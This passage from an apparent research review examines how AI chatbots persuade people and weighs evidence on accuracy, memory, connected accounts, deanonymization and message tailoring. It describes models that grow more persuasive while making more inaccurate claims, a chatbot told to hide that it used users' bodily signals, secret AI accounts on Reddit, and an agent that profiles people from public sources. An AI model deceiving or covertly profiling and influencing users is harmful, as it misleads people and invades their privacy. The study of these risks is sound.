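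This goes against a well-known view in political psychology that people mostly reject facts that threaten their group or identity, so a persuader has to appeal to those loyalties instead. The subtler strategies may still work when humans use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find a show of empathy less convincing from an AI. Deep canvassing also uses up turns on listening, which leaves fewer for making arguments in a conversation that ends after ten.

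A companion study of voters supports the finding about facts. Chatbots that didn't back up their arguments with evidence were less persuasive, according to Scientific American. Practical information can also be useful. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment on lifestyle choices in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and recommended specific vegan brands or universities. This practical detail was not GPT-4's only advantage, because it was also more agreeable than the human persuaders, though they were better at asking questions.

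The British study gives stronger evidence on claim density than the later comparison of debaters, canvassers and AI, because its researchers assigned the instructions at random. Instructions that led to more fact-checkable claims generally led to more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Still, an instruction to supply facts may change an LLM's tone and choice of arguments as well as the number of claims.

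Claim density can't easily explain the reward model's success. With the reward model, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.3. The reward model must have selected mainly for something else, such as how well a reply answered what the person had just said.

### The cost in accuracy

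Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web search rate 466,769 of the claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81 per cent of the claims met that threshold.

The methods that increased persuasion most tended to reduce that share:

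| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not detectable | +4.9 |
| Reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to supply facts | +2.3 on average | −10 to −16 in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Model size was an exception to the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Among the open models with identical further training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. So the trade-off seems to depend on how developers train and instruct a model.

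The study found little evidence that false claims made the AI more persuasive, although an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The researchers also told the large Llama to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to properly test whether false claims persuade.

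The UK AI Security Institute suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models run out of reliable facts when they make many claims. An LLM arguing for a congestion charge can choose well-established claims if it needs five, but may have to use weak or invented ones if it needs 25.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a persuader used every method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of LLM, training, instruction and personal data would work best, although personal data added less than half a point by itself. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people in this group who had initially disagreed, it was about 26 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these 500 conversations, and 30 per cent were inaccurate.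 Across all conversations, it averaged 5.6 claims, and 16 per cent were inaccurate. This works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the top 500, compared with about one overall.

### Arguing back less

The methods so far all change what the AI writes, but its persuasiveness may also depend on how people respond. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but an LLM wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue against whatever the person had said they preferred.

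Ordinary comparisons of AI and human persuaders can't separate the effect of better messages from the effect of knowing who wrote them. In these experiments, both groups talked to the same LLM with the same instructions, so only the label differed at the start. The conversations could diverge later as the LLM answered different replies, but the label caused any such divergence.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Thinking up reasons for a view tends to strengthen it, so people who don't argue back become less resistant to persuasion. Tomaino attributes the difference to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

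Three further tests fit this explanation. The AI label's advantage shrank when the experimenters told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message. If the advantage came from people thinking AI was more knowledgeable or impartial, the label should have helped the one-way message too.

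In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked to an LLM that the researchers described as either an AI tool or a human expert, and the label made no significant difference to how much their conspiracy beliefs changed. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports no detectable difference in counterarguing between people who thought they were talking to an AI and people who thought they were talking to a human. However, participants felt that the AI was less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

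The results may differ because of who the imaginary human was, at least in the experiment with an expert. People may see as little point in trying to change an expert's mind as an AI's, but enjoy arguing about exercise with another participant. They may also defend a belief about a conspiracy more readily than a preference for morning runs, whoever challenges it. If so, reduced counterarguing would matter most for everyday advice on what to buy or how to spend a weekend. This reduction is unlikely to explain the AI's lead over the debaters, since participants in those experiments weren't told whether they were talking to a person.

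### Whether persuasion by evidence is good news

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that the British results are good news for human reason. LLMs were most persuasive when they cited evidence, as human persuaders always have, and less persuasive when they used supposed psychological tricks. They had no secret method for bypassing people's judgement. Stafford infers that persuaders have to work with the facts, which over time favours whoever has the better case.

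Stafford expects other forces to limit the damage. Someone who hears one side from a chatbot will probably hear the other side elsewhere, especially during an election. If models begin to spread lies, people will trust them less and the models will lose influence. He compares them to books, which have contained lies for thousands of years without ending reasoned argument.

He considers the objection that each side will invent facts, or try to take over the institutions that produce them. He replies that this happens already and that some corruption is not complete corruption. A harder objection is that listeners can't tell which claims are true, as the debater experiments suggested. The finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones is therefore only partly reassuring, because lying doesn't seem to carry an immediate penalty either.

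Simon's narrow definition of persuasion requires reasons that people can inspect and reject, but few people could inspect 22 claims in a short conversation. They can still reasonably be persuaded by them, since a source that is right four times out of five deserves some belief. But training or instructions can lower the source's accuracy to 70 per cent without the listener noticing, so the listener will keep giving its claims the same weight.

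So Stafford's optimism depends on people discovering false claims often enough to matter, even if only afterwards, and then trusting the source less. The quiz in which people followed Claude less after finding that it had misled them offers some support, but people rarely get such clear feedback on complicated political or financial questions.

Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and was told not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when the researchers had warned them that it was politically biased. This supports Stafford's claim that persuasion depends on trust. A campaign could use the same warning to discredit an AI that was telling the truth.

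The pessimistic view is right only if people discover errors too late, after they have voted or spent the money, or never discover them, and if the opposing case is missing or too weak to undo the effect. Both conditions are easier to meet in private. A book contains the same lies for every reader, so one critic can expose them for everybody, but an assistant can tell each user something different. If the man with the savings heard a false claim about the fund, no journalist or rival adviser would know there was anything to correct.

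## What an assistant can learn about its user

To tailor what it says to each user, an assistant needs to know something about them. The man with the savings supplied much of this information himself when he mentioned his rent, his bank and his mother's medicines. Assistants can also learn from notes they keep between conversations, from accounts that users connect to them, and by piecing together details in ordinary text.

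### What users say outright

An assistant can learn about its users without tracking them. People who ask for help explain their circumstances, because the quality of the help depends on it. Someone who wants advice on asking for a pay rise will probably give her salary, describe her manager's temper and say whether she would leave if he refused.

Anyone using browsing history to learn a person's motives has to guess them from behaviour. Suppose a woman visits three websites about divorce. An advertiser who can see those visits may guess that she wants to leave her husband, but she could be helping her sister or writing a novel. Now suppose she asks an assistant how to tell her husband that she wants to separate. She explains that she will wait until their son has finished his exams, and that she is afraid of losing the house. She has now told the assistant about her plan and its timing,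 her relationships with her husband and son, and the fear that is holding her back. People who confide usually state their motives, and a persuader who wanted to tailor an argument would find that more useful than a list of pages they had visited.

What people tell an assistant can be inaccurate or incomplete. They leave out what embarrasses them, tell their own side of a quarrel and ask questions on behalf of "a friend". Browsing history can include site visits they would never mention to anyone. How much people confide also depends on how much they trust the assistant.

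### What the assistant stores

An LLM does not by itself retain anything between conversations, so the product built around it has to store information and supply it to the model again later. *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how OpenAI has changed the way ChatGPT does this. When memory launched in April 2024, it relied on users explicitly asking ChatGPT to remember something, and it saved only small amounts. A year later OpenAI added a background process called Dreaming, which goes through past chats without being asked and picks out what seems relevant to the user. In June 2026 a new version of Dreaming became the basis of the whole memory system.

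Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the new version can also revise memories as time passes. If a user said in March that she was training for an October marathon, a fixed note would be out of date by Christmas, but a system that updates its notes could record that the race is over. OpenAI released this version first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to free users within weeks. According to IT之家, OpenAI had also reduced the required computing power to about a fifth of its previous level, which makes keeping a profile of every user much cheaper.

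Users have less control over this kind of memory than over a list of facts they asked ChatGPT to save. *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that deleting a chat does not erase the memories ChatGPT has derived from it, and that the redesign limits the audit trail. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary can outlast a deleted conversation by 30 days. So the woman who deletes her chat about the separation may reasonably think the assistant no longer has that information, even though it could keep it for at least a while longer.

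### What connected accounts reveal

By August 2026, users could also let ChatGPT respond to events in their other accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describe scheduled tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, or when a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. Only Plus and Pro subscribers can create these tasks, and they must add ChatGPT to each Slack channel they want it to monitor. ChatGPT can also work on some websites that require a login, and it may stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI states that the model never sees the user's password, and users can delete the browsing records.

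An inbox contains much that its owner never decided to tell an assistant, such as hospital appointments, overdue bills and an argument with a brother who has not agreed to the assistant's access. Connected accounts also show when things happen. The congestion-charge campaign needed this information to wait for a woman's lonely evening, and an assistant that starts work whenever a message arrives is well placed to gather it.

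The release notes describe these connections as a way to get tasks done, such as summarising an email announcing that registration has opened. They are evidence of what the assistant could see, but not evidence that OpenAI uses this information to profile or influence anyone.

### What a model can infer from ordinary text

Attribute inference means working out unstated facts about a person, such as their age, home town or income, from what they write. Suppose a user asks for lunchbox ideas for a child in P3, and a week later asks how to treat damp in a tenement flat. "P3" is the third year of primary school in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and tenement flats are typical of Scottish cities, so the user probably has a child of about seven and lives in Glasgow or Edinburgh. An attentive person could work this out too, but no company would pay someone to read millions of conversations for such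 clues.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, treat it as well established that LLMs can infer personal attributes from forum posts. They tested the harder task of finding out who wrote the posts. Their system has three steps:

1. An LLM extracts details that bear on identity from everything a pseudonymous person has written.
2. A search compares the meaning of those details with a large set of candidate profiles and picks out the closest.
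3. An LLM reasons about the best candidates and rejects those that don't fit.

The researchers tested the system on sets of accounts whose correct matches they already knew. One set linked users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. Another linked the accounts of people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, and a third split each person's Reddit history into an earlier and a later half. At best, the system achieved 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision. If 1,000 people each had a true match, it would find 680 of them and make about 76 false matches. The best method without an LLM found almost no matches at that level of precision.

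The Hacker News users may have been unusually easy to identify, because the researchers confirmed their identities using references to other sites in the users' own profiles. People trying to stay anonymous probably reveal less. But in a separate test with internet access, Lermen and colleagues also identified people from their conversations with Anthropic's AI interviewer, which are closer to how people write to an assistant. An assistant often already has its user's name, so the first step is what matters for persuasion, because it shows how much personal information ordinary writing contains.

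An AI that knows a user's name can find out more about them from public sources. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person using only sources that anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate and gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to do the same work.

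Some of the findings came from combining facts that were harmless separately. The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which consisted of the street's initials and the house number. In another case, it compared a partner's and an ex-partner's accounts of their relationships and found that the dates overlapped. The volunteer confirmed that there had been an affair. Paleka and colleagues chose these examples because they were surprising, and the agent made such discoveries only occasionally.

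These dossiers reduce one advantage an assistant might have over other persuaders, because a campaign or a fraudster can now afford to research a stranger. They are a weaker substitute for what people confide in an assistant. The dates of an affair may be found online, but the woman's fear of losing her house is probably recorded only in her conversation with the assistant.

### Guessing what someone wants to hide

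The people in these studies had left their information where others could find it, or had agreed to be investigated. The UK AI Security Institute has also tested inference when the other person has a reason to mislead. In its guessing game, one player has a personal fact and may lie about it, while the other tries to infer it. The institute compared people with 35 models released between 2024 and 2026.

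Lying makes a direct question nearly useless, so a good guesser has to use indirect evidence. Suppose the fact is whether a player has children, and half of all players do. When asked, 90 per cent of the childless players say no, but so do 60 per cent of the parents, who are lying. After hearing "no", the guesser should lower the probability that the player is a parent only from 50 to 40 per cent. The guesser then asks about weekends, and the player mentions being up before seven on Saturdays. If 60 per cent of parents would say that and 20 per cent of other people, the odds that the player is a parent become

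(0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 2,

or two to one. That is a probability of 67 per cent, despite the denial. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two answers are independent once one knows whether the player is a parent.) An LLM might do well at this because it has absorbed a huge amount of text about which details tend to go together.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on studies with more than 80,000 participants and lists inference about people among the abilities the institute has demonstrated in AI models. The institute's Anna Gausen made a stronger claim in her talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, about an earlier set of games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. She called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting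 secret information but gave no scores.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes from earlier research that people detect deception barely above chance, so a model could be "superhuman" at it and still often be wrong. But someone who confides in an assistant is usually trying to be understood, which makes the model's task much easier than in a game against a liar.

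Even if an assistant could guess perfectly what a user is like, this would not show that the knowledge helps it change the user's mind.

### Reading the body

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it receives information that people hardly know they are giving. Twenty-four participants each had four spoken conversations in a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, argued against an opinion they had chosen from a list, in replies of at most two sentences. In two of the conversations, it received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't see any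 difference.

The researchers revealed the sensing only after the first two conversations, one of which had used it. They measured how persuasive participants found the chatbot and, separately, how far participants moved towards its position. Both measures used scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Conversations | Difference with sensing on | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | Before disclosure | +1.42 | 0.66 to 2.17 |
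| Rated persuasiveness | After disclosure | +0.33 | −0.11 to 0.78 |
| Movement towards the chatbot's position | All four | +0.57 | 0.06 to 1.07 |

The first result is the largest, but it measures how participants rated the chatbot. One participant thought its points were valid but kept their own opinion. The change in attitude is smaller and much less certain. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. This result combines conversations from before and after the sensing was disclosed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hidden sensing. The researchers detected no difference between the two halves, but a study of 24 people could easily miss one.

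On a 0–100 scale, a shift of 0.57 would be about 9.5 points, with a plausible range from 1 to 18. That is surprisingly large, given that the best AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points in total in the experiments with debaters. If sensing has an effect, it is probably towards the lower end of that range.

It is also unclear whether the bodily signals caused the persuasion. When Wei and colleagues turned sensing off, they removed both the data and the instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it. In a pilot test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both, in 15 per cent when it had only the instructions and in 3 per cent when it had only the data. So the signals did change what the model wrote, but the pilot did not measure persuasion. The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing on, when 68 per cent of its replies contained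 a question mark, compared with 92 per cent with sensing off. If a more assertive style caused the effect, a developer could get the same result without sensors by instructing the model to write that way. A fairer test would give the model the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

Ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness fell sharply after the researchers disclosed the sensing. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity may have contributed. Participants' movement towards the chatbot's position showed no similar drop. Knowing about the sensors did not make their influence easy to spot. One participant still "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals after the disclosure.

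## Whether fitting an argument to the person makes it more persuasive

Knowing about a person makes a persuader more effective only if that knowledge changes what the persuader should say. If the same argument works best on everybody, the personal details add nothing.

### When tailoring can help

Suppose the campaign for the congestion charge has two messages, one about children's lungs (A) and one about quicker deliveries (B). The public consists of two equally large groups, parents and shopkeepers. The messages move them by these invented numbers of points:

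| Message | Parents | Shopkeepers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (children's lungs) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B (quicker deliveries) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the campaign sends everyone the same message, it gets 4 points whichever it chooses. If it sends each group the message that suits it, it gets (6 + 5) ÷ 2, or 5.5 points. The gain from tailoring is the difference, 1.5 points. In general:

gain = (average over people of each person's best message effect) − (average effect of the best single message)

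If e(i, m) is the effect of message m on person i, and there are N people, this becomes

gain = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ e(i, m) − maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ e(i, m),

where maxₘ means the highest value that any available message achieves. The gain can't be negative, because each person's best message works at least as well on that person as the common one does. But it is zero whenever one message is best for everyone, even if some people are much easier to move than others. If A moved parents by 6 points and shopkeepers by 3, while B moved them by 4 and 1, the campaign should send A to both groups. Personal data could still help it decide whom to contact, but not what to tell them.

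The formula also assumes that the campaign always knows which message suits whom. If it got every match wrong, parents would move by 3 points and shopkeepers by 2, an average of 2.5. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, it gets

0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 4.6 points.

A 30 per cent error rate cuts the gain from 1.5 points to 0.6. At a 50 per cent error rate the gain is zero, and above that the campaign would do better with a single message.

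Researchers disagree about how often the most persuasive message differs from person to person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite studies in which political messages affected people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. They also cite a large study by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographic and political traits gave an advantage on only some issues.

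### Evidence that tailoring helps

Direct tests with LLMs are fairly recent. Hölbling and colleagues reviewed studies comparing AI and human persuaders and found only one that explicitly used personalisation, so their meta-analysis can't show whether personalising an argument makes it more persuasive.

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each person a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the ten-minute debate.

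Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data had 81.2 per cent higher odds of bringing people closer to its side (plausible range 26.0 to 160.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In an even contest they are 1 to 1, so raising them by 81.2 per cent makes them 1.812 to 1, and the corresponding probability is

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

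Excluding ties, GPT-4 was a more persuasive debate opponent than a human 64.4 per cent of the time. Neither this figure nor the 81 per cent figure is the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

This figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, with a range from 16.2 per cent lower to 77.3 per cent higher. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent. The same conversion as before gives a win rate of about 60 per cent.

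The evidence for this smaller figure is also weaker. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the P-value for the difference between them was 0.04. If the data made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The plausible range runs from almost no effect to slightly more than double the odds.

Salvi and colleagues found no such benefit when human debaters received the same data. They also found that GPT-4 used much the same kinds of words with and without the data. If tailoring worked, it probably did so by changing which argument GPT-4 chose, which word counts would not detect. That choice may have mattered more than usual because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. An AI that can make 25 claims in a conversation has less need to choose between them.

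The debate format also complicates the result, because people who argue for a side tend to talk themselves into it. On average, participants moved towards the side they had to defend in every condition except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal data. It is unclear whether the same advantage would appear when people only listen or ask questions, as they usually do with an assistant.

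Psychologists have mostly tailored messages to personality rather than demographics, often using the "Big Five" traits of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with ChatGPT-written messages about consumer products, health and politics. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports that people found messages that matched their personality more persuasive, particularly for extraversion and openness, and in some cases would pay more for the product. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a similar effect for political advertisements matched to people's openness in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*.

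Much of this research compares messages written for opposite ends of a trait. For example, participants might see one advertisement aimed at outgoing people and one aimed at reserved people, and mark on a scale which is more persuasive. This measures the difference between a matched message and a mismatched one. In the congestion-charge example, that difference would be 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 points, twice the actual gain from tailoring. A campaign deciding whether to tailor needs to know whether the matched message beats the best message it could send to everyone.

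In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared an advertisement's ratings from its intended audience with its ratings from other people. They showed 400 people a phone advertisement aimed at either open or neurotic people. Participants high in openness rated the AI-written advertisement for open people at 4.14 out of 5, and other participants rated it at 3.71. The advertisement for neurotic people did no better with its intended audience. Because personality can't be randomly assigned, the higher rating from open participants may not be due to the targeting. People who are open to new experiences may like any advertisement for a new phone.

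### Evidence that it adds little

Hackenburg and Margetts included the comparison that personality studies often lack. In their experiment with 8,587 Americans, GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. One group read a message written without any information about them. Another group read a message tailored to between one and nine facts they had given about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation or party. A third group read a message tailored to incorrect facts, and a control group read no message.

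The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in points relative to the control group.

| Issue | Untailored | Tailored to correct facts | Tailored to incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, correctly tailored arguments were 1.4 points less persuasive than untailored ones. That difference could be chance, since the reported P-value of 0.226 implies a range from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it is strong evidence against a large one. On China and NATO, tailoring made the arguments detectably less persuasive. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added only 0.13 points, which could also be chance.

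The NATO results show how much the choice of comparison matters. Messages tailored to correct facts beat those tailored to incorrect facts by 4.7 points, but the untailored message beat both. Without the untailored group, researchers would have reported a clear success for tailoring.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found no detectable advantage for tailored messages. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view. In one condition it wrote a generic message, and in another it used the participant's demographic and political traits to tailor the message. Both kinds of message moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

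Argyle and colleagues estimate that they would have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points. That is fairly sensitive given the effects usually expected from tailoring, but it is still about half of a 3-point effect, so the experiments would probably have missed tailoring that made the messages a quarter more persuasive.

The largest test is the British study of 19 LLMs, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data in conversations:

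- They gave the LLM the participant's initial rating of the issue and the participant's written explanation for it.
- They trained LLMs on past conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose between the LLM's draft replies.

Personal data added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Since the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, tailoring made it about 5 per cent more persuasive. Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence added about five times as much.

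This is the best single estimate for tailored political conversation. The study was large enough to detect a gain of less than half a point, and it measured changes in attitude rather than judgements about which message sounded better. The estimate also shows that tailoring has some benefit. A campaign that already had the data and the chatbot would have little reason not to use tailoring, but the gain may not be worth buying data for.

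Tests of real advertisements also provide little evidence that tailoring helps. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to write advertisements for a travel article and paid Meta to show them in Britain. They ran separate tests for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. In each test, some people saw an advertisement written for a general audience and others saw one of three tailored versions. One version adapted the tone to the group, another introduced themes that the LLM associated with the group, and the third emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest the group.

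The advertisements reached about 12,700 people, and none of the three methods detectably increased likes, comments, shares and saves overall. Adapting the tone seems to have put older people off. Of the older people who saw that version, 14 per cent engaged with it, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw the general advertisement. In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults all preferred the general version.

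These tests compare advertisements under real conditions, but they aren't proper randomised experiments. Meta's system assigns each advertisement to a different group of people, then selects who in that group sees it based on who seems likely to respond. Liking an advertisement for a travel article is also very different from changing one's mind.

Tailoring did affect who saw the advertisements when El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta choose the audience entirely. An image with no text went to an audience that was 63 per cent male. Adding text in a tone aimed at women reduced the male share to 54 per cent. But two of the three versions for older people reached a smaller share of older people than the image alone did, about 8 per cent compared with 14 per cent. Tailored text may therefore change who sees an advertisement more than it changes how people respond.

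### When the tailoring is wrong

A persuader with incomplete data will sometimes get people wrong, and the example of the two messages suggests that this could make a message less persuasive. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with requests for money. They showed each participant six short social media posts for cancer charities and let the participant divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the others.

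The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw three posts from each kind of writer: one general post, one for their own group and one for a very different group. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see a post for older, right-leaning, religious men.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailoring a post wrongly made it less persuasive, while tailoring it correctly brought no detectable benefit over a general post. Among people who gave money, the share going to correctly tailored posts was 3.8 percentage points larger than the share going to wrongly tailored ones (plausible range 0.3 to 7.3).

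In the second experiment, with 642 people, correct tailoring did help. Each correctly tailored post received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 per cent for a general post and 11.0 per cent for a wrongly tailored one. Among donors, the correctly tailored posts received a share of the money 7.2 percentage points larger than the general posts did (2.3 to 12.2). Wrong tailoring did not reduce donations this time.

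Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment in the second, so the new benefit of tailoring doesn't establish that GPT-4.5 can tailor successfully. The participants and the human writers were different. In the first experiment, the writers had academic training in behavioural science and wrote for all kinds of groups. In the second, they were members of the public who wrote for people like themselves and could win a $10 prize. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from the human posts, but the data can't confirm this, because the researchers detected no difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

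Ratings of the posts support the same conclusion. In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated its wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55. Wrong tailoring made no detectable difference to the ratings of human posts. This may be because GPT-4.5 wrote more obviously for its intended audience than people did, so its wrongly tailored posts seemed more out of place.

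Participants divided a tiny, fixed sum among the posts. The experiment therefore shows which posts attracted a larger share, but not whether tailoring increases the total given, which a charity would also want to know.

### The Reddit experiment

The secret experiment on the Reddit forum also tested tailoring. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' unpublished summary, explains that some of the AI accounts' replies used only the post they were answering. For other replies, an LLM first read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

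On this forum, people mark replies that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that they marked 18.0 per cent of the tailored replies (plausible range 13 to 25) and 16.8 per cent of the untailored ones (12 to 23). The ranges overlap almost completely, so the experiment is not good evidence that tailoring helped, though it could have missed a moderate benefit.

This result deserves less weight than the published ones. Only a short summary is available, and the analysis left out more than half of the 1,061 posts that the accounts had replied to, because those posts were later deleted. If a certain kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the comparison would be biased. The forum users had also not consented. The University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study, but the researchers planned to tell the forum about it only after it had ended. Most participants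 in the other experiments had agreed to take part in research. The Facebook and Instagram users who saw the test advertisements had not, but the researchers did not profile them from their past posts.

### Why the results conflict

The results may conflict less than they seem. Salvi and colleagues estimated how much personal data added to GPT-4's persuasiveness, but the uncertainty range starts near zero, so their result is compatible with a small benefit like the one in the British study. Small experiments that barely detect an effect also tend to overestimate it, because a smaller estimate would not have counted as an effect. Chance and mismatched comparisons could explain much of the disagreement, though researchers have also proposed other explanations.

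One possible explanation is that the personal data were too thin. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that ten simple demographic facts were a poor test of tailoring, and that richer psychological information might work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not show tailoring to be ineffective in general. But they pointed out that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes and are the facts campaigns actually have.

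A lack of data can't explain why Salvi and colleagues got a positive result from only six facts. It is a more plausible explanation if the missing information is of a different kind, such as people's fears and motives. The explanation is also more relevant to assistants than to campaigns, because people tell assistants about their fears and motives, which no electoral register contains.

LLMs may also make poor use of the data they get. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have portrayed the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately or stereotyped them. A message written as if all religious people over 60 think alike may irritate many of them.

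Xu and colleagues found that tailoring can also leave a message with too little information about the product. In their first experiment, 189 people in China compared messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines that GPT-4 had written for different personalities. Matching the message to the person helped in only one of the four combinations of trait and product. The researchers noticed that the smartwatch message for open people focused on art and individuality, with little about what the watch could do. In a second experiment, they told GPT-4 to mention the same main features in every version and vary only the style. Matching then had a consistent effect, though people were again rating one version against another.

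Argyle and colleagues' tailored messages may instead have differed too little from the general ones. When the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary, they found that the two kinds made largely the same arguments and differed mainly in presentation. If a father and a shopkeeper both hear about air quality in slightly different words, tailoring can't make the message much more persuasive.

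Tailoring also adds less when the best general message is strong. Suppose the congestion-charge campaign finds a message C, about safer streets, that moves parents and shopkeepers by 5 points each. Sending parents A and shopkeepers either B or C still yields 5.5 points, so perfect tailoring now adds only 0.5. A campaign that chooses between A and B and is right 70 per cent of the time still gets 4.6, less than the 5 it would get by sending everybody C. It would have to be right more than 83 per cent of the time to do better.

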